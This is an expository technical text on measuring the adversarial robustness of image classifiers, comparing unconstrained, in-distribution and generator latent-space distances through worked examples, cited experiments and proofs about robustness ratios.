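### Outputs that are possible but improbable

The definition of r_in uses only the generator's range, so any output counts as in-distribution, however unlikely it is. A Gaussian prior excludes no latent vector, because it gives every one a positive density.

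Suppose a classifier in the line example labels every output "positive" until z reaches 6, and "negative" beyond that. The generator produces a "negative" output about once in a billion draws, so the classifier's answer is practically constant on the data. Yet r_in at (3, 0) is 15, the distance to (18, 0). The problem grows with the number of latent coordinates. A random Gaussian vector with 100 coordinates almost always has a length between 8 and 12. Vectors of length 30 are also in the domain of g, but the generator's training never included anything like them, and g may map them to outputs that don't resemble the data.

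Improbable outputs can also lie between the classes. A continuous generator maps its connected latent space to a connected range, even if the real data form separate clusters. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) shows a trained flow joining separate clusters with a thin filament of low density. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains that a flow whose prior has fewer clusters than the data must put some probability in the empty space between them, and *Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space* (2023) extends the point to GANs.

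If a filament of generated outputs joins two classes, the classifier's answer must change somewhere along it, possibly at an output that resembles neither class. On the concentric spheres, if a perfect classifier's boundary ran midway between the spheres, a filament across the gap would halve r_in for a point beside it, from 0.3 to 0.15. A class-conditional generator avoids filaments between classes, but not between separate clusters within one class.

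One remedy is to limit the latent vector. When Stutz and colleagues attacked classifiers through learned generators, they kept each of the ten latent coordinates between −2 and 2. A Gaussian coordinate falls in that interval about 95% of the time, but all ten do so in only 63% of draws. With 100 coordinates, the same limit would exclude about 99% of what the generator ordinarily produces. A limit on the length of the whole vector would suit a high-dimensional Gaussian better. With any such limit, r_in depends on the threshold as well as on the generator and the classifier. In the example with the change at z = 6, limiting z to between −4 and 4 raises r_in from 15 to infinity.

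The choice of prior has a similar effect. BigGAN, the generator that Zhang and colleagues used for the colour images, originally drew its latent vectors from a Gaussian with the extremes cut off. They replaced this with a standard Gaussian, which left the function g unchanged but allowed latent vectors that the truncated prior rules out.

### Generators that reach every input

A normalizing flow is the extreme case of this problem because its range is the entire input space. Requiring the changed input to be a generator output therefore excludes no inputs, and r_in equals r_unc.

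Even slight thickness in the model can cause this. Suppose the generator in the line example becomes g(z1, z2) = (3·z1, 0.01·z2), which models the data as a line with slight vertical noise. Nearly all samples still lie within 0.03 of the line. But the generator can now reach (2.97, −0.30) by setting z2 to about −30, so r_in at (3, 0) drops from 3 to 0.30. Any nonzero amount of noise has this effect, however small. Two generators that fit the data almost equally well can therefore give values of r_in that differ by a factor of ten.

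A limit on probability restores the distinction. If both latent coordinates have to stay between −3 and 3, the vertical change can't exceed 0.03, and the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes is (0.30, −0.03), at a distance of 2.70. Widening the limits to ±10 reduces the distance to 2.00. When the generator can produce every input, the threshold limits which inputs count, as the range does for a low-dimensional generator, so a reported r_in means little without the threshold. *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (2020) uses a related restriction, searching only near the latent vector of the original image.

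The limit can also apply to the image's probability density. For a flow, this equals the latent vector's density divided by the factor by which g stretches volume at that point, as *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) sets out. The two limits differ when the stretching varies, because a high-density latent vector in a strongly stretched region can produce a low-density image. Limiting image density is easier with a flow than with a GAN, which gives no exact density for its images.

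A density limit is only as reliable as the model that computes the density. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) demonstrates attacks on the likelihoods of flows, for inputs both inside and outside the data distribution. Because of the same weakness, a search for the shortest permitted change could end at an input to which the flow assigns too high a likelihood.

Some newer attacks replace the hard limit with a preference. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate adversarial images, describes one that samples from the product of two terms, one favouring images that the classifier gives a chosen wrong label and the other favouring images close in meaning to the original. Another attack moves along a low-dimensional surface inside the latent space of a diffusion model. Neither attack minimises the change, so the distance between the original and the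 resulting image is at best an upper bound on r_in, and only if the resulting image lies within the range and probability limit that define r_in.

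## Latent-space robustness: the smallest change to the generator's input

Latent-space robustness searches the same generator outputs as r_in but measures the change in the latent vector instead of the input. For a latent vector z, Fawzi and colleagues define it as

r_Z(z) = min ‖r‖ such that f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(g(z)),

where ‖r‖ is the l2 length. In the line example, the input (3, 0) comes from z = 1 and the answer changes at z = 0, so r_Z is 1. As with r_in, the classifier's large weight on x2 has no effect.

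The shortest latent change that alters a classifier's label may not produce the nearest input with a different label. Suppose a generator maps z to (z, 0) when z is negative and to (10z, 0) otherwise, and the classifier's label changes at (−2, 0) and at (10, 0). Starting from z = 0, the shortest latent change that alters the label is 1 unit to the right, so r_Z is 1, but this moves the input by 10. The nearest input with a different label is 2 units to the left, so r_in is 2.

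Fawzi and colleagues measure r_Z on the grounds that latent vectors of natural images break an image down into meaningful factors, such as illumination or the features of an object. If so, r_Z would measure how much these factors must change to alter the classifier's answer. Ordinary GAN training doesn't guarantee such factors, because it rewards only realistic outputs.

### Why the units differ

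In the line example, r_Z = 1 is measured in standard deviations of the prior, whereas r_unc = 0.30 and r_in = 3 are distances in the plane. Changing the plane's units from metres to centimetres would turn 0.30 and 3 into 30 and 300 but leave r_Z at 1, so it is not meaningful that r_Z lies between the other two. How far a small latent step moves the classifier's input depends on the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives.

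Fawzi and colleagues divide r_Z by the average length of a latent vector, and the other two measures by the average length of an image. This removes the units but doesn't put the measures on a common scale. If colour values run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, distances between images double, but the lengths of the images do not, because zero now represents mid-grey instead of black. This changes the normalised r_in and r_unc but not the normalised r_Z.

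The latent scale does have the advantage of showing how unusual a change is. In the earlier example, where the classifier's answer changes only at z = 6, r_in at (3, 0) is 15, which doesn't show how rare the changed input is. The corresponding r_Z is 5, or five standard deviations. On house numbers, the normalised r_Z of Fawzi and colleagues' three networks was between 0.0061 and 0.0066 at the 25th percentile. Latent vectors with 100 coordinates have an average length of about 10, so for a quarter of the generated images the answer changed with a latent change shorter than 0.07, which is small enough to leave a typical latent vector at a typical length.

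### Other spaces called "latent"

Researchers also use "latent space" for the activations of a classifier's hidden layers. Perturbing those activations is a different test, because it bypasses the earlier layers and may produce activations that no input could. The size of the perturbation needed also depends on how the network scales its activations. If one layer's outputs are multiplied by ten and the next layer's weights are divided by ten, the classifier's predictions stay the same, but the perturbation needed to change them is ten times larger. Measuring r_Z changes nothing inside the classifier and depends only on its predictions for generated inputs.

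### The same data with a different r_Z

r_Z depends on how the generator arranges its outputs in the latent space, and the data don't fully determine that arrangement. Take a generator with two latent coordinates that produces a flat sheet in three dimensions, g(z1, z2) = (3·z1, 3·z2, 0), and a classifier A that answers "positive" when the first input coordinate is above zero. The latent vector (2, 0) produces the input (6, 0, 0). There r_Z is 2 and r_in is 6.

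A modified generator first rotates each latent vector about the origin by a quarter turn for every unit of its length, then applies the original generator. The rotation preserves length, and a standard Gaussian spreads its probability evenly around each circle centred on the origin, so the rotated vectors still follow a standard Gaussian and the data distribution is unchanged. r_in is therefore still 6. The input (6, 0, 0) now comes from another latent vector of length 2. Lengthening that vector to 3 rotates it by another quarter turn and moves the output to (0, 9, 0), which is on the boundary, so r_Z is at most 1. With ten times as much rotation per unit of length, r_Z is at most 0.1.

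The ranking of classifiers can change too. Suppose classifier B labels points within 10.5 of the origin "positive" and points beyond that "negative". This boundary corresponds to a latent length of 3.5. The rotation doesn't change lengths, so it doesn't affect B's r_Z.

| Classifier | r_in at (6, 0, 0) | r_Z, original generator | r_Z, rotating generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | at most 1 |
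| B | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Classifier A is more robust than B under the original generator and less robust under the rotating one, although the data and both classifiers are the same.

Statisticians call this freedom a lack of identifiability. According to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), the latent space of a general model of this kind is fixed only up to a smooth invertible transformation. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) gives a simple proof for priors with independent coordinates, converting each coordinate to a standard Gaussian and then rotating the whole vector. Rotation by a fixed angle preserves all latent distances, and therefore r_Z, but the conversion does not. For example, some generators draw each coordinate uniformly from between −1 and 1. On that scale, the step from 0.9 to 0.99 has length 0.09, but after conversion to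 a standard Gaussian its length is 0.93.

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) gives a more favourable result for a Gaussian prior and a piecewise-affine generator, which is made of linear pieces, as ReLU networks are. Under its assumptions, the data distribution determines such a generator up to a fixed rotation or reflection, which leaves r_Z unchanged. The result excludes a rotation that varies with length, because such a rotation is not piecewise affine. But the result covers only generators that produce exactly the same distribution. A large enough ReLU network can closely approximate the varying rotation, so two generators that fit the data almost equally well can still give different values of r_Z. Comparisons between classifiers therefore need a fixed generator, and a ranking that holds across several separately trained generators is better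 evidence than a ranking from one.

### An early search with random samples

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already searched for the closest latent vector that changes a classifier's answer. They started from real inputs and wanted adversarial examples that look like real data. Since a real input has no known latent vector, they trained an inverter, a network that estimates one, alongside a GAN. They measured the distance from this estimate to the nearest latent vector whose output the classifier labels differently from the original input. If the classifier already labels the output generated from the estimate differently, the distance is zero. r_Z avoids this problem by comparing one generated input with another.

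The search drew 5,000 random latent vectors close to the estimated one, then widened the range in steps of 0.01 until at least one generated output changed the classifier's prediction. It kept the closest vector that did so. A faster version began with a wide range and narrowed it. Neither version needs the classifier's gradients, so Zhao and colleagues could test a random forest, which has none, as well as a neural network. However, random samples cover few of the directions in a latent space of 64 or 128 dimensions, and the distance found is only an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the prediction.

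On handwritten digits, a random forest with 90.45% accuracy often changed its answer after smaller changes in shape than a neural network with 98.71% accuracy did. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the forest was less robust. On photographs of churches and towers, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. Such changes are meaningful, but some may turn a church into a tower, which would make the classifier's new answer correct.

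### Noise that preserves the latent distribution

A team of three researchers later built a set of robustness metrics on latent distances, first released in 2020. They began with random noise. Simply adding Gaussian noise to a latent vector tends to lengthen it, and a vector that is too long may produce an unrealistic image. They therefore shrink the vector as well:

z′ = (z + ε·n) / √(1 + ε²),

where n is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and ε sets the strength of the noise. Each coordinate of z has variance 1 and each coordinate of ε·n has variance ε², so dividing by √(1 + ε²) returns the total variance to 1. If z follows the prior, so does z′. With ε = 0 nothing changes, and as ε grows z′ becomes a new random vector unrelated to z.

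The formula amounts to shrinking z by a fixed proportion, the decay factor, and then adding noise. The decay factor is 1 − 1/√(1 + ε²), which is 10.6% for ε = 0.5 and 29.3% for ε = 1. To measure worst-case robustness, the team kept the shrinking step and replaced the noise with the shortest perturbation that causes an error. Under Gaussian noise, a perturbation's probability density depends only on its l2 length, so the shortest such perturbation is also the most probable, which is a reason to use l2 in the latent space.

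When ε is above zero, this distance differs from r_Z because it starts from the shrunken vector. In the line example with ε = 1, z = 1 first shrinks to 0.71, so the distance to the boundary is 0.71 instead of 1. The team also used a separate generator, or a separate autoencoder, for each class. A change counts when the classifier no longer predicts the class that the generator was trained to produce, so an output that is already misclassified has a distance of zero.

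Three of the metrics cover a whole dataset:

- Latent accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with no perturbation.
- Latent severity is the average length of the shortest perturbation that causes an error, so a higher value means more robustness.
- Latent accuracy under attack is the share of images that stay correct under every perturbation up to a fixed length.

Each has a generation version, which starts from random latent vectors, and a reconstruction version, which starts from the estimated latent vectors of real images. Another metric is the share of a single image's noisy copies that the classifier labels correctly. The team divided every latent length by the square root of the number of latent coordinates, so a random latent vector has a length of about 1.

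They searched for errors with projected gradient descent on the latent perturbation. To find the shortest perturbation, they started with a generous limit on its length, then restarted with the limit lowered to the length of the best result so far. They also tried DeepFool, the algorithm that Fawzi and colleagues used for all three measures, but it often diverged when the generator and classifier were combined. Limiting the size of the gradients made it converge, though often not within a few steps. This is a reason to treat Fawzi and colleagues' r_Z values as upper bounds, but it doesn't show that their search failed, because their generators and classifiers were different. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, by Speth, Jasper and colleagues, uses a latent gradient search for another purpose, to find realistic test cases for networks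 such as traffic-sign classifiers.

### Fifteen classifiers on each dataset

The team tested the metrics on MNIST (handwritten digits), CelebA (photographs of faces, labelled female or male) and LSUN (photographs of scenes, here bedrooms and outdoor churches). The digit generators had 64 latent coordinates and the autoencoders for photographs had 511. For each dataset, the team trained three small networks in each of five ways. This table gives the CelebA averages for ε = 0.5, starting from reconstructed images. Unconstrained severity is the average l2 length of the shortest change to the image itself that causes an error, divided by the square root of the number of colour values.

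| Training | Clean accuracy | Unconstrained severity | Latent severity | Latent accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.070 | 22.0% |
| Several passes | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.095 | 33.8% |
| Altered images (shifts, colours, erasures) | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.090 | 30.4% |
| Images with strong Gaussian noise | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.088 | 26.6% |
| Alterations and noise | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.082 | 24.2% |

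Networks trained on noisy images were about four times as robust to unconstrained changes as networks given several passes of ordinary training, but their latent severity was slightly lower. The networks with the highest clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed real images) also had the highest latent robustness on both metrics.

The other two datasets are less tidy. Calculated from the five group averages on each dataset, the correlations are:

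| Dataset | Latent severity and clean accuracy | Latent severity and unconstrained severity | Latent accuracy under attack and clean accuracy | Latent accuracy under attack and unconstrained severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| CelebA | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.96 | −0.36 |
| LSUN | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.83 | −0.38 |

With only five averages per dataset, one group can change a correlation coefficient substantially. On LSUN, the networks trained on noisy images had the lowest clean accuracy (92.8%) and the highest latent severity (0.103), which explains much of the weak correlation there. Still, all six correlations with clean accuracy are positive. This is partly because the metrics count an image as a failure if the classifier gets it wrong before any perturbation. That effect is probably small, because nearly all the networks labelled more than 90% of the reconstructions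 correctly, but fewer than half of the images were still labelled correctly after the attack.

The team suggested that accuracy measures failures on random natural inputs and latent robustness measures failures on the worst natural inputs nearby, so the two should rise together. They called this explanation speculative, but it fits the concentric-spheres experiment, where networks with fewer errors on the data also had errors further away.

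The link between latent-space and unconstrained robustness is inconclusive because it can be positive or negative depending on the metric. An average distance and the share of images beyond a fixed distance can rank classifiers differently, as in the invented example of two classifiers with five inputs. The team also used different search strategies in the two spaces, which could distort the comparison.

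The shortest latent perturbations were about as long for the noise-trained networks as for the others, but they moved the images further in input space. Networks with similar latent robustness can therefore differ in how much the image changes before they misclassify it.

### A smaller test on ImageNet

For ImageNet, the team used BigGAN with 128 latent coordinates and tested five existing classifiers, one of which was robust. They used only generated images, because they had no inverter and a gradient search for the latent vector of each real image would have been too slow.

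Across the five classifiers, the latent robustness metrics had correlations of 0.79 to 0.97 with accuracy on the generated images, 0.47 to 0.68 with clean accuracy, and 0.16 to 0.57 with unconstrained severity. The robust classifier's unconstrained severity was nearly 14 times that of the best ordinary one, but with ε = 0.5 its latent severity was only about 5% higher. Five classifiers are too few to settle how the measures are related, but the robust classifier's results show that a large gain in unconstrained robustness can come with almost none in latent-space robustness.

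### Changes that exploit the generator

Some of the latent perturbations worked by making the generator fail. On MNIST they were about a third as long as a typical latent vector, and they pushed latent vectors outside the regions the generators were trained on. On CelebA they were much shorter, and many changed faces looked close to the originals. But with ε = 0.5, about half of the shortest perturbations produced visible artefacts, even though the changed latent vectors were on average more probable under the prior than the originals. Artefacts were less of a problem with ε = 1, which shrinks the latent vector more. A probable latent vector therefore doesn't guarantee a realistic image, and a small r_Z can reflect a defect in the generator as well as a weakness in the classifier.

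Latent severity also depends on whether the starting image is reconstructed or generated. In the CelebA group with the highest clean accuracy, it was 0.095 for reconstructed images but 0.067 for generated ones. The team attributes this to the lower quality of the generated images, which made the classifiers less confident about them from the start. Fawzi and colleagues measured robustness on generated images, so their r_Z values could be lower than those for real images.

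### Attacks in the latent spaces of diffusion models

Newer attacks on image classifiers often use diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues 18 papers on such attacks. Some attacks estimate the latent representation of a real image, change it and generate a new image from the result. Others steer the denoising steps towards an image that the classifier will get wrong, so there may be no single latent change to measure. A third kind changes activations inside the diffusion model's network, which is a different "latent space".

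These attacks are designed to have a high success rate, and many are also designed to fool classifiers other than the one they were developed on. Alotaibi and Ahmed compare attacks on five criteria, which include success rate and transfer between classifiers but not the length of the latent change. They report a success rate of nearly 100% for one method against leading robust classifiers, but r_Z can't be calculated from that rate.

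In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) changed the latent codes of 1,000 ImageNet photographs in the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The autoencoder compresses each image into a latent code, and the diffusion model learns which codes correspond to realistic images. These codes do not follow a standard Gaussian prior, so the distance between two codes cannot be read directly as a number of standard deviations.

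Shaar and colleagues' attack searches the latent space for images that raise one classifier's loss, and it penalises colour changes above 16/255. It therefore limits distance in the input space, as r_in does, here under the l-infinity norm, but sets no limit on the latent change. When they designed the images on a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on average 89.9% of the time across nine classifiers, including that ResNet-50. The best of seven other attacks reached 83.4%. On one vision transformer, whose architecture is very different, the rates were 71.3% and 49.5%.

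The pixel limit only weakly constrained the attack. Shaar and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the mean squared difference between two images rises. An image within 16/255 of the original at every colour value must score at least 24.0 decibels, but the attacked images averaged 22.3, so the attack often exceeded the limit. In a simpler version of the attack, removing the penalty raised the average success rate only from 96.5% to 96.8%. The attacked images also did not reliably look natural, since eight people asked to spot modified pictures took only 19% of them for originals.

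Part of the distance came from the autoencoder. Encoding and decoding the photographs with no latent change gave an average score of 26.0 decibels and an attack success rate of 10.2%. The measured change in a real photograph therefore includes reconstruction error as well as the effect of the latent perturbation, and the classifier can give a wrong answer even when the latent change is zero.

Against adversarially trained classifiers, the attack designed on ResNet-50 succeeded 57.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the next best attack. This could mean that training against small pixel changes protects less well against changes made through a generator, as the CelebA and ImageNet results suggest. But the attack also made pixel changes larger than its stated limit, and the success rates don't separate the two effects.

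## What the gaps between the three measures prove

The unconstrained measure also allows every in-distribution change, so the shortest unconstrained change can't be longer than the shortest in-distribution one. Therefore r_unc ≤ r_in for every classifier and generator, and the robustness ratio, r_in divided by r_unc, is at least 1. In the line example it is about 10.

Latent-space robustness has different units, so comparing it with r_in requires a way to convert latent distances into input distances. Fawzi and colleagues use a modulus of continuity for the generator. This is an increasing function ω such that two latent vectors a distance t apart always produce outputs at most ω(t) apart:

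‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖).

The shortest latent change that alters the answer has length r_Z, so the output it leads to is at most ω(r_Z) from x. The nearest output with a different answer can't be further away than that one, which gives the full chain:

r_unc ≤ r_in ≤ ω(r_Z).

In the line example, the generator triples every distance, so ω(t) = 3t. Since r_Z is 1, ω(r_Z) is 3, which equals r_in. The bound is often looser because ω is set by the region where the generator stretches distances most. For the earlier generator that multiplies positive latent numbers by 10 and leaves negative ones unchanged, ω(t) = 10t. The bound on r_in at z = 0 is therefore 10, although r_in is 2.

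Fawzi and colleagues also allow discontinuous generators, so the data can consist of separate pieces. Suppose g(z1, z2) is (z1, 0) when z2 is negative and (z1, 2) otherwise. The data then form two parallel lines, one for each class. From z = (0, −0.01), a latent step of 0.01 reaches the other line, so a perfect classifier has an r_Z of 0.01 and an r_in of 2. r_in can therefore be large even when r_Z is tiny. The reverse is also possible if the manifold folds back on itself.

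### The angle between the gradient and the data

All three measures have simple approximations close to x if we assume that the classifier's scores and the generator are nearly linear there. Let s be the winning label's margin over a rival, and let w be the gradient of that margin with respect to the input. A small change v in the input changes the margin by about w·v, and the classifier's answer changes once the margin has fallen by s.

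- If v can point anywhere, r_unc is about s/‖w‖, the same first-order estimate that DeepFool uses.
- If v must stay on the data manifold, only tangent directions are available. Let P be the projection that keeps the tangent part of a vector and discards the perpendicular part. Only Pw affects the margin, so r_in is about s/‖Pw‖.
- A small latent change r moves the input by Jr, where J is the generator's Jacobian. The margin changes by w·Jr, which equals (Jᵀw)·r, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. So r_Z is about s/‖Jᵀw‖.

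At the input (3, 0) in the line example, s = 3, w = (1, 10), Pw = (1, 0) and Jᵀw = 3. The formulas give 3/√101 ≈ 0.30 for the unconstrained measure, 3 for the in-distribution measure and 1 for the latent-space measure. These values are exact because everything in the example is linear.

Dividing the second formula by the first gives a robustness ratio of ‖w‖/‖Pw‖. This equals 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and the tangent space. In the line example the ratio is √101, about 10, and θ is about 84 degrees. The squared length of w divides into a tangent share of cos²θ and an off-manifold share of sin²θ, so each ratio corresponds to a share:

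| Robustness ratio | Angle θ | Off-manifold share of the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0% |
| 1.41 | 45° | 50% |
| 2 | 60° | 75% |
| 5 | 78.5° | 96% |
| 10 | 84.3° | 99% |
| 30 | 88.1° | 99.9% |

The off-manifold share of the squared gradient can also be estimated using noise, without searching for a decision boundary. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) add Gaussian noise to an input and calculate the average squared change in the classifier's score. They repeat this with only the off-manifold part of the noise and divide the second result by the first. They prove that this quotient equals the off-manifold share when the noise is very weak.

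With more than two labels, the ratio may not correspond to any single angle, because the nearest rival can differ between the two measures. Suppose the data run horizontally and two rivals each have a margin of 1, with gradient (0.1, 2) for rival A and (1, 0) for rival B. A is nearest without constraints, so r_unc is 0.5, and B is nearest along the data, so r_in is 1. The ratio is therefore 2, while the angle formula gives 20 for A alone and 1 for B alone. The overall ratio always lies between the values for the two rivals that set the distances.

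Curvature causes larger errors. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the classifier labels a point "positive" when x1 is above 0.5. At (1, 0) the tangent is vertical and the gradient is horizontal, so θ is 90 degrees and the formula gives an infinite ratio. The actual ratio is 2, because r_unc is 0.5 and the nearest point on the circle with a different label, (0.5, 0.87), is at a distance of 1. A direction can therefore be off-manifold at one input even though the data vary along it at others. Here, the data vary horizontally at every point on the circle except (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

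### The ratio expected by chance

Most directions in the input space are off-manifold, so a classifier's gradient will be mostly off-manifold unless something aligns it with the data. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in m dimensions average 1/m, so a d-dimensional subspace contains, on average, d/m of the vector's squared length. A gradient unrelated to a d-dimensional tangent space therefore has cos²θ ≈ d/m and a robustness ratio of about √(m/d).

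Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this for a fixed classifier and a random subspace in *Robustness of classifiers*. By their theorem, a linear classifier with two labels, 3,072 inputs and a 100-dimensional subspace has a ratio between 4.7 and 6.8 with at least 90% probability, and the estimate √(m/d) is 5.5. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve little over the relevant distances.

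They also tested the estimate on four trained networks, two for small images and two for ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace with between a quarter and a hundredth as many dimensions as the input. They then searched it for the shortest change that altered the network's answer and divided that length by the unconstrained distance. The average ratio was at most 10% above √(d/m), which suggests that these networks' boundaries are fairly flat near the data.

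The baseline depends on the dimension chosen for the data. For CIFAR-10, it is 5.5 if the dimension is taken as 100, the number of latent variables in a generator, but 12.4 if it is taken as 20, the estimated dimension of the data. Fawzi and colleagues enlarged their house-number images to 64 × 64 pixels, which gives a baseline of 11. The baseline is only a rough guide when there are very few dimensions. In the plane, for example, it is 1.41, but a line in a random direction gives a ratio of 10 or more about 6% of the time.

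A classifier's gradient can be mostly off-manifold and still be more closely aligned with the data than this baseline. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a ratio of 3 with a 100-dimensional generator. By the angle formula, 89% of its squared gradient is off-manifold. The other 11% lies in only 3.3% of the dimensions, where a random gradient would have about 3.3%. A ratio well above the baseline of 5.5 would mean the gradient is less aligned with the data than chance.

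Real tangent spaces aren't random, however, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to change together. A network may respond more or less strongly to such smooth changes for reasons unrelated to its training labels, so even an untrained network may not match the baseline, which describes a classifier with no alignment to the data.

### Why the data don't determine the ratio

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proved that a function's values on a manifold do not determine its slopes perpendicular to the manifold. Under mild technical conditions, any smooth function on the data manifold can be extended to a smooth function on the whole input space with any chosen perpendicular slopes, provided those slopes vary smoothly along the manifold.

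The proof first builds the new function in small regions. Near each point of the manifold, it uses coordinates in which the first d run along the manifold and the others are zero on it. It adds each of the others, multiplied by the chosen slope, to the original function. These terms are zero on the manifold, so they change the slopes there but not the values. The proof then blends the regional functions with smooth weights that sum to 1. These functions all agree on the manifold, so blending preserves the values and slopes there.

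The construction is simple on a flat manifold. In the line example, the score x1 + λ·x2 gives the same answers on the data for every λ, and its robustness ratio is √(1 + λ²). Anders and colleagues give a similar example with a bank's loan model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds a third input, taxes, which are always 0.4 times income. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score changes nothing for real applicants, because the added term is always zero. The weights become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, so the model now appears to hardly use gender in a gradient-based explanation. By the angle formula, the same addition raises the robustness ratio from about 1.001 to about 1,190.

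Neural networks can do this too, at least approximately. Anders and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the outputs of existing image classifiers while making their gradients form a picture of the number 42. Classification accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

In the exact construction, the function's values on the manifold determine the tangent part of the gradient, Pw, so Pw stays the same. This leaves r_in and r_Z unchanged, while r_unc can become arbitrarily small. A large robustness ratio therefore can't be a property of the data alone.

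The theorem is about which functions exist, not which ones training finds. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the internal activations of language models, but cautions that the off-manifold behaviour of trained networks isn't arbitrary. The network's capacity and the training method's preference for some functions over others constrain it.

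### A classifier with a ratio of at most 2

The data set no upper limit on the ratio, but it is always possible to change a classifier's off-manifold answers so that the ratio is at most 2. Fawzi and colleagues do this by giving every input the answer that the original classifier f gives to the nearest generator output:

f̃(x′) = f(g(z*)), where z* minimises ‖g(z) − x′‖.

A generator output is its own nearest point, so the new classifier f̃ agrees with f on all generated data and has the same error rate and r_in. Fawzi and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that f̃'s r_unc is at least r_in/2.

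To prove this, let x be a generator output and let x′ be any input that f̃ classifies differently from x. Let p be the generator output nearest to x′.

1. f̃ gives x′ the answer f(p), so f(p) differs from f(x). The distance from x to p is therefore at least r_in.
2. Both x and p are generator outputs, and p is the one nearest to x′. So p is no further from x′ than x is.
3. Going from x to x′ and then on to p covers at most twice the distance from x to x′. The direct distance from x to p can't be longer.

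So r_in is at most twice the distance from x to x′. This holds for every x′ that the classifier labels differently from x, including the closest, so r_unc is at least r_in/2. The proof assumes only that each input has a nearest generator output, so it applies to any classifier and any curvature of the manifold.

The two parallel lines show that the factor of 2 can't be improved. With one class on x2 = 0 and the other on x2 = 2, a perfect classifier has an r_in of 2 everywhere on the data. The nearest-point rule puts the boundary at x2 = 1, so r_unc is 1. No classifier that labels the data the same way can have an r_unc above 1 at both (0, 0) and (0, 2), because its label has to change somewhere on the segment between them, and every point on that segment is within 1 of one end.

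Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the decision axis as the set of points equally close to two class manifolds. If f is correct on all the data, this axis is the boundary of the nearest-point rule. For concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.3, the axis under l2 is a sphere of radius 1.15. A point on the inner sphere has an r_in of 0.3 and an r_unc of 0.15, so the factor of 2 is also exact for these spheres.

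The norm used to find the nearest output must match the norm used to measure robustness. In 500 dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's construction puts the l-infinity decision axis 0.033 from the inner sphere at the points where a coordinate axis crosses that sphere. If the classifier finds the nearest output under l-infinity, its l2 robustness at those points is at most 0.033, far below the 0.15 that Theorem 2 guarantees for l2 projection.

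Theorem 2 also leaves r_in unchanged, so if small in-distribution changes can alter the original classifier's output, they can alter the new one's too. The new classifier may be more complicated, since Fawzi and colleagues point out that the nearest-point version of a linear classifier is generally not linear.

### What a ratio above 2 proves

Suppose r_in is more than twice r_unc at some generator output x. Let x′ be the closest input to x that gets a different answer from x, and let p be the generator output nearest to x′. By the second and third steps of the proof, p is at most 2·r_unc from x, which is less than r_in. Every generator output that close to x gets the same answer as x, so the classifier gives x′ a different answer from p, the nearest generator output.

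In the line example, x′ is just beyond (2.97, −0.30), and the nearest data point, p, is directly above it on the line. The classifier labels x′ negative and p positive, so the label changes somewhere along the segment between them. With the l2 norm, this segment is always perpendicular to the manifold if the manifold is smooth and has no edge at p. The classifier therefore responds to a change that is purely off-manifold at p.

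This conclusion depends on several premises.

- The ratio must use the true distances. Overestimating r_unc is harmless, because it makes the ratio look smaller than it is. Overestimating r_in can make a ratio below 2 look like one above 2, so the proof needs a lower bound on r_in, which an ordinary search doesn't give.
- Both distances must use the same norm.
- The starting input must be a generator output. For a real photograph at distance δ from the range, the argument still works if r_in is greater than 2·r_unc + δ.
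- The ratio must exceed 2 at an individual input. Fawzi and colleagues report the 25th percentile of each measure, and for all six of their networks the quotient of the two percentiles is above 2. If r_in were at most twice r_unc at every input, this quotient couldn't exceed 2. So if the distances are accurate, some inputs have a ratio above 2, but the quotient doesn't show how many.
- The range must match the data manifold. Otherwise the result concerns directions in which the generator's outputs don't vary, and real data may vary in some of them.

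A tester can avoid relying on the first premise by checking the conclusion directly. After finding an adversarial example x′, the tester searches for the generator output nearest to x′ and compares the classifier's labels for the two. This doesn't require r_in, but the search for the nearest output can also fail.

A ratio below 2 doesn't prove that off-manifold changes have no effect on the classifier. Suppose the boundary in the line example is x1 + x2 = 0. At (3, 0), r_unc is 3/√2, or about 2.12, and r_in is 3, so the ratio is √2. Yet the score depends on x2 exactly as much as on x1. The classifier labels a point just beyond the closest boundary point, (1.5, −1.5), as negative, while the nearest data point, (1.5, 0), is positive.

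What a ratio between 1 and 2 means depends on the shape of the data. If the data lie on a single straight line and the classifier is linear, any ratio above 1 shows that the gradient has an off-manifold component. If the data lie on two parallel lines, however, a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest data point can have a ratio of 2.

### Sensitivity and accuracy

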